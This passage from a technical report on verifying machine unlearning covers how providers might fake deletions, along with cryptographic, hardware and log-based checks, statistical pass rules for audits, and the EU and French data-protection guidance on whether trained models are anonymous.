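- A deceiving provider deletes other records of the same kind. The model then responds differently to the records named in the request than to unseen ones.

On three image collections, the checks for neglecting and deceiving providers were right more than 90% of the time on average, and the estimates of the deleted amount were off by 4.8% to 8.2%. An accuracy of 90% is too low to justify a penalty. Suppose 10 of 100 providers cheat, and the test classifies 90% of each group correctly. It flags nine cheats and nine honest providers, so half of the providers it flags are honest.

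Zhou, Zhu and Liu propose a test that needs access to the model's internal activity but not its weights. For each record in the forget set, the auditor compares the original and unlearned models in four respects: which units are most active, how far the record's internal representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours have changed, and whether it is still close to other records of its class. The auditor makes the same comparison for retained records, since any update changes a model somewhat. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" to find out how large a difference chance could produce. The provider passes only if at least two of the four measures show a clear effect on the forgotten records.

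The test was right in 98.9% of cases for whole classes and 94.9% for individual pictures, and it rejected the two deceptions over 99% of the time. The same team had designed those deceptions to leave the internal activity unchanged, so a provider that knew about the new test might evade it more often. In the main experiments, the unlearning requests for individual pictures covered 10% of the training data, so the results are weak evidence for how the test would handle a single customer's photograph. The test also works only if the activity comes from the submitted model and customers use that same model.

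### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

The cheating that Zhang and colleagues describe builds on Thudi and colleagues' argument that different datasets can produce the same model. A model normally trains on small batches of records, and each step changes the weights by the average of the changes that the batch's records would make separately. Suppose two records in a batch would move a weight by 2 and 4, so the step moves it by 3. A batch whose records would move it by 1 and 5 would also move it by 3. If the provider has to delete the record that contributed 4, it can replace the first batch with the second in its log and leave the model unchanged.

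A real model has far too many weights for such an easy match, but the replacement only has to be close enough for the auditor to accept. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from the same source, suitable replacements become almost certain to exist as batches grow. They compare the model to a Lego castle built from borrowed blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and only one was used, the builder can return the unused block to whichever friend asks, without changing the castle.

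The final weights therefore can't prove that the provider deleted a record. A training log may not help, because the provider owns the log and can rewrite the steps that used the record. Querying the model can't prove deletion either, because two models with identical weights give identical answers (apart from random sampling), however they were trained.

Behavioural tests can still check claims about what the model does now. They can also provide strong evidence that a provider did not delete something, because another history may be possible without being likely. For example, a model that reproduces a random ten-digit canary might have guessed the number, but the chance of that is one in ten billion.

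In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a provider could rewrite its training log without being detected. Repeating an honest training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. The replacement batches produced by existing methods caused errors often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences. An auditor who tolerates only ordinary rounding differences would therefore detect them. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that finding an exact replacement made of valid data, such as real pixel values, may be computationally infeasible.

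Strict tolerances work against a provider that rewrites the log of an old training run, but not against one that actually retrains on carefully chosen records, because each of its steps is genuine and can be repeated without error. To prevent that, the auditor has to control how the provider chooses the batches.

### Cryptographic proofs of unlearning

Providers can use cryptographic proofs for deletion as well as for fine-tuning. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, by Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, the provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model and training data without revealing them. After every round of training or deletion, the provider proves that it used the agreed algorithm to get the new model from the old one. A user who requested deletion also receives a proof that their record is no longer in the training set. The system keeps a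 permanent list of deleted records, and every later proof has to show that none of them has been added back.

The proofs take a lot of computation even for tiny models. The table gives the times for training on 100 records with ten features each.

| Model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Neural network with two hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
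| Neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these models has only about 50 weights, so the method is far from practical for a commercial language model. Proving a deletion can be faster than proving the training. For ten records and the linear model, proving the deletion took about five minutes with full retraining, but 53 seconds with an approximate method that raises the loss on the deleted records. The faster proof shows only that the provider ran the approximate method correctly. The behavioural tests are still needed to check whether that method removes the records' influence.

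Users also have to check every later update, or pay someone to do it, to be sure that their data has not come back. The proof that a record is absent covers only that exact record, so a slightly different copy could still be in the training set.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that earlier proofs don't stop a provider from choosing convenient batches. Their system picks batches with a verifiable random function, whose output the provider cannot influence and others can check. Near-duplicates remain a problem, because a random batch may contain a record that has almost the same effect as the deleted one. The provider therefore also has to prove how similar the effects are, so that the auditor can flag suspicious records. But a flagged record may belong to another customer who never asked for deletion, and the provider may be entitled to train on it.

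### Trusted hardware and update logs

Trusted hardware can replace the cryptographic proof. The provider runs the training and the deletion inside an enclave, and the chip signs a hash of the result. The provider then doesn't have to compute a separate proof, although the hardware can still slow training, as the record-keeping in AFTune did. This approach requires trust in the chip maker, and Eisenhofer and colleagues list other weaknesses: the protected memory is limited, training on graphics processors is difficult, and attackers may learn secrets from side effects such as timing. According to Wang and colleagues, trusted hardware alone also does not prevent a provider from choosing convenient batches.

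Hash-chained logs cost the least and prove the least. In *AuditableLLM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the provider record each update as it happens. Every entry contains a description of the update, the time and a hash of the change in the weights. The system then calculates

new chain value = H(previous chain value, H(description, hash of the weight change, time))

where H is a standard hash function. If someone later alters, removes or reorders an entry, the recorded chain values no longer match. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, a slowdown of 5.7%, when the team fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on film ratings. The auditor needs neither the data nor the weights to check the chain.

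A provider that holds the only copy of the log could rewrite all of it and recalculate every chain value. The auditor should therefore collect the latest chain value regularly or have an independent service timestamp it. Li and colleagues assume that the provider carries out its updates as declared but may later want to hide some of them. They acknowledge that a fully dishonest provider could train a model elsewhere and invent a consistent log for it.

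*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) suggests that the provider keep a log jointly with one or two of the parties that contribute data, so that it can't rewrite the log alone. *TrustErase* (2026) puts more trust in a central authority, which trains the original model. The authority later checks that the provider has built the requested change into the model, and compares the model's behaviour with a reference. It makes sense to check both the procedure and the result, because a provider could follow the correct procedure and still get a poor result, or reach a good result through a false procedure.

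### How closely should a regulator inspect?

Inspections cost money, and a provider that expects them may change its behaviour. *Governing AI Forgetting* models this as a game between an auditor and a provider. The provider chooses ε, the looseness of its unlearning. A higher ε keeps the model more accurate but is easier to detect. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, each of which costs c. If any inspection fails, the provider pays a fine p to the auditor and has to unlearn properly. In the simplest version of the model,

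chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mε)

and the auditor's best number of inspections is

m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

if ε is greater than c/p, and zero otherwise. The table applies these formulas to a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per inspection. The number of inspections is an average, so it need not be whole.

| ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
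| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

The auditor inspects most when the cheating is moderate. If the provider unlearns almost perfectly, the expected fines don't cover the cost of inspecting, and if it cheats badly, a few inspections are enough. The paper's most surprising result is that when fines are high and there are already many deletion requests, the auditor should inspect less as requests increase further. Honest unlearning damages the model more as requests increase, so the provider unlearns less thoroughly, which makes the cheating easier to detect.

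The auditor also does better in the model by announcing the number of inspections in advance, but this measure includes income from fines and savings on inspections. If the auditor cares enough about money, announcing the number leads to fewer inspections and weaker unlearning. The result is therefore not a sufficient reason for a regulator to announce the number if its only aim is to protect the people who requested deletion.

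The detection formula is also too optimistic. The main analysis assumes that inspections never accuse an honest provider. But under the definition of (ε,δ)-indistinguishability, a test without false alarms can detect at most a share δ of the violations, which is almost none. If the auditor accepts a 5% false alarm rate, a single inspection can detect a provider with ε = 1 at most about 14% of the time, while the formula gives 63%. Repeating the inspections also increases the number of false alarms. With seven independent inspections at 5% each, about 30% of honest providers would fail at least one.

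The analysis also makes the strong assumption that inspections are independent, which is unlikely when they all test the same model. It further assumes that the auditor knows what share of the data the provider had to delete and how much unlearning damages the model, and that the fine is fixed in advance. The numbers used in it come from an experiment with a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 1,000 pictures. The general point, that the auditor should account for the provider's likely response, is more reliable than any particular number of inspections.

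### Secret probes and early commitments

The auditor can announce how many inspections will take place without revealing what they contain. A provider can prepare for questions it knows in advance, so the auditor should write new ones for each audit and choose among them at random. Suppose a provider has prepared acceptable answers to 90% of the possible question wordings. If the auditor asks 20 questions chosen at random, there is about a 12% chance that the provider has prepared for all of them. With 50 questions, the chance is about 0.5%. The auditor should reuse questions the provider has seen only to compare results over time.

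The order of events matters as well:

1. The provider commits to the original and the changed model by sending the auditor a hash of each set of weights.
2. The auditor fixes the questions, the comparison records and the threshold for passing, and gives a hash of them to a third party. The provider can later confirm that the auditor did not change the rules after seeing the answers.
3. Only then does the auditor send the questions. Zhou, Zhu and Liu similarly keep their comparison records hidden until the provider has submitted its model.
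4. The auditor sends some of the questions again through ordinary customer accounts, at unpredictable times, and compares the answers with those from the audit.

A hash of the committed weights is useful only if an enclave or a trusted third party confirms that the answers came from those weights. The simplest way to detect whether the provider gives auditors a special model is to ask questions through customer accounts. Answers can also vary because of random sampling, so the auditor has to compare many of them. To limit the privacy risk, the auditor should use planted records for the repeated questions where possible.

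## How do test results become a verdict?

An audit produces counts, such as the number of leaks in 300 answers or the number of questions that a model no longer answers correctly. To turn the counts into a verdict, the provider and the auditor agree on a pass rule before testing. It has four parts:

- the measure, which is the quantity that the auditor will calculate
- the margin, which is the worst value that still counts as keeping the promise
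- the error rate, which is the highest acceptable chance of passing a model whose true value is at or beyond the margin
- the sample size

The provider passes only if the results would be unlikely if the claim were false. Forget Quality starts from the opposite assumption, that the claim is true, so a short test favours the provider because it may not produce enough evidence to reject the claim.

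The margin should depend on the consequences of an error, for example how many extra wrong answers the provider's customers would accept. An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. The same applies to smaller choices, such as whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

### An audit of an invented model

Suppose a provider fine-tunes a language model on a shop's customer emails, which the auditor never sees. Before training, the provider adds emails from 300 invented customers, each with a random ten-digit account number. It keeps another 3,000 invented customers out of the training data. Later, the provider unlearns the 300 and some real customers who have asked for deletion, and corrects 200 of the shop's policies.

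| Declared goal | Measure | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not give out deleted account numbers | Share of the 300 invented customers whose number appears in the answer to one probe each | the upper limit is below 1% |
| The model keeps its other knowledge | Net loss on 2,000 questions put to the model before and after the change | the upper limit is below 2 percentage points |
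| The corrections work | Share of the 200 policies for which the model gives the new answer and rejects the old one | the lower limit is above 90% |
| Outsiders cannot recognise deleted records | Share of the 300 flagged by a membership test that flags 1% of the 3,000 | the upper limit is below 5% |

The limits are one-sided 95% confidence limits, so each test has a 5% error rate. An upper limit is the highest true value that is reasonably compatible with the results.

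### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose the auditor finds no leaks. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of finding none in n independent probes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 probes, the limit on the leak rate is 0.99%, so the model passes. With 40 probes, the limit is 7.2%, and a model that leaks one in 15 customers' numbers could have produced the same clean result. Dividing 3 by the number of probes gives nearly the same limits.

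No number of clean probes can prove a provider's claim that its model never leaks, though one confirmed leak refutes it. The provider has to state a leak rate before a test can support the claim.

Passing only models with no leaks also fails some good models. A model with a true leak rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of leaking at least once in 300 probes. The auditor can reduce this risk by using more probes and allowing one or two leaks. All three rules in the table keep the upper limit below 1%.

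| Leaks allowed | Probes needed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% leak rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The auditor has to choose one of these rules in advance, because starting with 299 probes and moving to 473 after finding a leak gives a bad model two chances to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every leak. If an automated judge misses a fifth of them and flags none in 300 probes, the limit is about 1.25% instead of 1%.

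#### Forty questions about two people

TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, but they concern only two invented authors. If a model has forgotten one answer about an author, it has probably forgotten others about her too, so the 40 results are not independent. A standard approximation from survey statistics shows how much this matters:

effective number of probes = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of questions about each person, and r measures how similar one person's results are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

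| Similarity r | Effective number of probes | Upper limit after no leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | about 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% |

In the worst case, the auditor has tested two people and learned almost nothing about the rest. The invented audit therefore uses each of its 300 probes on a different customer. Ten questions about each of 30 customers would have been easier to prepare but would have provided much weaker evidence.

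### Testing that a loss stays within a margin

Of the 2,000 questions about other knowledge, the changed model gets 90 wrong that the original model got right, and 60 right that the original got wrong. The net loss is 30 questions, or 1.5 percentage points. This is below the 2-point margin, but it is only an estimate. For L questions lost and G gained out of n, the upper limit is approximately

(L − G)/n + 1.645 × √(((L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)²) / n)

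The second part allows for chance, and its 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 5%. Here the second part is about 1.0 point, so the upper limit is about 2.5 points and the model fails.

With 10,000 questions and the same rates (450 lost and 300 gained), the allowance for chance shrinks to 0.45 points. The limit is then about 1.95 points, and the model passes even though it has lost just as much knowledge as before. The larger test leaves almost no doubt that the loss is real, but it also shows that the loss is below the maximum the provider promised.

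An auditor who checked only for a statistically significant loss would sometimes reach the opposite verdict. For example, if 9 of 200 questions are lost and 6 are gained, the loss is not significant, but its upper limit is 4.7 points.

Even 10,000 questions are not comfortable here. If the true loss is 1.5 points, a new test of that size would pass the model only about 57% of the time. To plan for an 80% chance, the auditor needs roughly

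n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.075 / (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 18,500 questions

where 0.84 is the value that goes with 80%, and 0.075 is the share of questions on which the two versions differ. The denominator is the square of the distance between the margin and the expected loss. If the provider had reduced the true loss to 1 point, about a quarter as many questions would do.

### The other two results

The model gives the new answer and rejects the old one for 190 of the 200 policies. The lower limit is about 92%, so the corrections pass. They would have failed with 187 or fewer, even though 187 out of 200 is 93.5%.

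The membership test flags 11 of the 300 deleted customers, or 3.7%. The upper confidence limit on that rate is about 6%, so the model fails this goal. It would have passed with eight or fewer flagged.

A failure under these rules means only that the provider has not shown what it declared. The claim may still be true, since the true loss of knowledge could be as low as 0.5 points and the test could be flagging fewer than 5% of deleted customers. The auditor can conclude that a claim is false only if the opposite limit also lies beyond the margin. Reports should therefore distinguish between supported, contradicted and undecided claims. In this audit, two claims are supported and two are undecided.

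### Many tests and repeated attempts

The effect of running many tests depends on how the auditor uses the results. If the model has to pass all of them, extra tests don't make it easier for a false claim to succeed, because a model that breaks one promise still has to pass the test of that promise. But each extra test gives an honest provider another chance to fail. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 66% with four tests and 12% with 20.

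When a provider needs only one success, each additional test gives it another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model leaks at exactly the 1% margin in each of 20 languages, and the auditor tests each language separately at a 5% error rate. There is about a 64% chance that at least one language passes, and the provider could advertise that language. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. This lowers the rate to 0.25% per language, so a clean result requires about 600 probes in each language instead of 299.

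Retesting after a failure is also a form of multiple testing. Suppose the provider in the invented audit asks for a second test of retained knowledge with 10,000 fresh questions. If the plan had allowed two attempts, the auditor would have given each an error rate of 2.5%, which raises the standard-error multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96. The upper limit would then be 2.04 points, and the model would narrowly fail again. The earlier pass with 10,000 questions counts only if the auditor planned that test from the start.

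Providers can also use the audit questions to tune the model. With 2,000 questions, chance typically moves the estimated loss by about 0.6 points. If a provider tries 20 equally good versions and submits the best-scoring one, its loss would look about 1.1 points smaller than it is, assuming chance affects each version independently. The real effect is probably smaller, because all versions answer the same questions. Training on the questions can undermine the test far more, as it did in Peleg and colleagues' experiments with NPO.

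The auditor should therefore give the provider one set of questions for development and keep another set sealed for a single final test.

### Separate verdicts or one score?

A provider may prefer to report one number. In the invented audit, the model avoided leaks on 100% of probes, kept 98.5% of its score on other questions, completed 95% of the corrections and hid 96.3% of the deleted records from the membership test. The average is about 97%, even though the results failed to support two of the four claims. A different model could leak one account number in ten and still reach the same average if it did well enough on the other tests, but better answers about shoe returns would not make up for the harm to customers whose numbers leaked.

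There is still a good case for combining results. The provider has to make one decision about whether to release the model, and if one version forgets better while another retains more, somebody has to weigh forgetting against retention. A formula agreed in advance shows how they were weighed and prevents the provider from publicising whichever of many scores looks best.

Combining results can also detect damage that separate tests miss. Suppose the 2,000 questions cover ten subjects with 200 questions each, and the model has lost about 1.5 points in every subject. No single subject shows a clear loss, because chance could move each result by about two points. All 2,000 results together clearly show that the model has lost knowledge.

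This argument supports pooling questions that test the same declared goal, but not averaging a score for privacy leaks with one for general knowledge. The auditor should give each goal its own verdict and approve the change only if all the essential goals pass. A combined score is then useful for choosing among the versions that passed.

### Erasure and accuracy under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates two duties, to erase and to correct personal data, that correspond closely to these tests. Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay in certain cases, for example when they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase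 inaccurate data. Article 16 lets people demand a correction. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes the view that people whose data was used to train a model must be able to exercise these rights, according to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*.

These duties concern information about people. The accuracy rule would cover a model that gives a customer's old address as her current one, but not the shop's returns policy. Whether the duties apply to the model itself, as well as to the training data, depends on whether the model contains personal data.

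### When does a model count as anonymous?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for every person in the training data, that someone will extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider any means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can reach.

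The word "every" affects which measure to use. If the shop had 50,000 customers, a leak rate just under 1% could mean leaks about nearly 500 of them. An average over 300 invented customers also can't show that the most exposed real customer is safe. To support a claim of anonymity, an auditor has to look for the records at greatest risk, including rare and repeated ones.

The EDPB lists attacks that a provider's tests could cover:

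- attribute inference, which works out a fact about a person, and membership inference
- exfiltration, which takes data out of the model
- regurgitation, in which the model repeats training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from the model to the kind of data it trained on
- reconstruction, which tries to rebuild training records

It adds that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. The invented audit covered one simple form of extraction and one membership test, so even a perfect result would not have shown resistance to other attacks, such as reconstruction. The audit also checked only whether particular customers' data had been deleted, and a model that no longer holds their data may still hold personal data about everyone else.

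Authorities should also look at the provider's records, including who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and what the results were. If these don't show that the provider took effective measures, an authority can conclude that the provider has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A pass rule dated before the test is useful evidence because it shows that the provider did not choose the standard after seeing the score.

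The 2024 opinion relies on older advice about anonymisation, which the EDPB intends to replace with *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB adopted a draft in July 2026 and, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), accepted comments until 30 October. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the draft treats anonymity as relative, so the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If the final version keeps this approach, an auditor will have to name the organisation for which a model is supposed to be anonymous.

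### France's guidance and the PANAME tests

The CNIL turned the EDPB's opinion into practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Providers should first look for signs that a model has memorised personal data, such as rare or duplicated records, a large number of weights for the amount of training data, and fine-tuning on personal data. In most cases, they will then have to test the model with attacks. If the provider concedes that the model contains personal data but claims that filters or access limits make the whole system anonymous, it has to test the system in every case.

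The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. Its example is a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract some personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are, which affects the safeguards it needs.

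Providers should repeat the analysis regularly, because new attacks can overturn an earlier conclusion. If someone extracts personal data, the provider may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours. In serious cases, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or remove the model. A provider that tested carefully and reacted properly is not necessarily at fault if an unforeseeable new attack later succeeds.

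Many companies lack the expertise to run these attacks. In *PANAME* (2025), the CNIL announced a project to help them, called Privacy Auditing of AI Models. Its partners are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. They planned to spend 18 months building a shared software library, because most published attacks exist only as experimental code. Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that the first version appeared on 7 December 2026.

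The PANAME library covers membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction attacks, with or without access to the model's internals. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* lists five steps: connecting to the model, preparing the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and writing a report. About thirty companies tried the library before its release. The partners warn that a test that finds no leak can't rule one out.

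Such tests can raise legal questions because attacking a model that may have trained on personal data can itself count as processing personal data, as the CNIL notes in its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to try the library. Participants had to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment, limit access to authorised staff and make no decisions about individuals from the results. Stand-in data reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a question about an invented customer can still make the model reveal a real customer's details.

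### Declaring changes before making them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that comes closer to a pass rule agreed in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the intended changes to a device's AI software, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

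For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a scan-reading model every year on images from new hospitals. It could specify in advance how many held-out scans it will use and how large a drop in accuracy would stop the update. The FDA's procedure concerns safety and effectiveness, not unlearning, but a provider that handles deletion requests every month could write the same kind of plan. The plan would name the unlearning procedure, the pass rule for each goal, and what happens to the model if a test fails.

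None of these authorities sets a general numerical threshold for the tests. The GDPR refers to reasonable steps, while the EDPB and the CNIL require an insignificant likelihood but give no percentage. PANAME measures risk but does not set an acceptable level, and in an FDA plan the manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria for its own device. The 1% leak rate and the 2-point loss in the invented audit therefore have no legal standing. A provider that uses such figures has to justify them, and an authority may find them too lenient.
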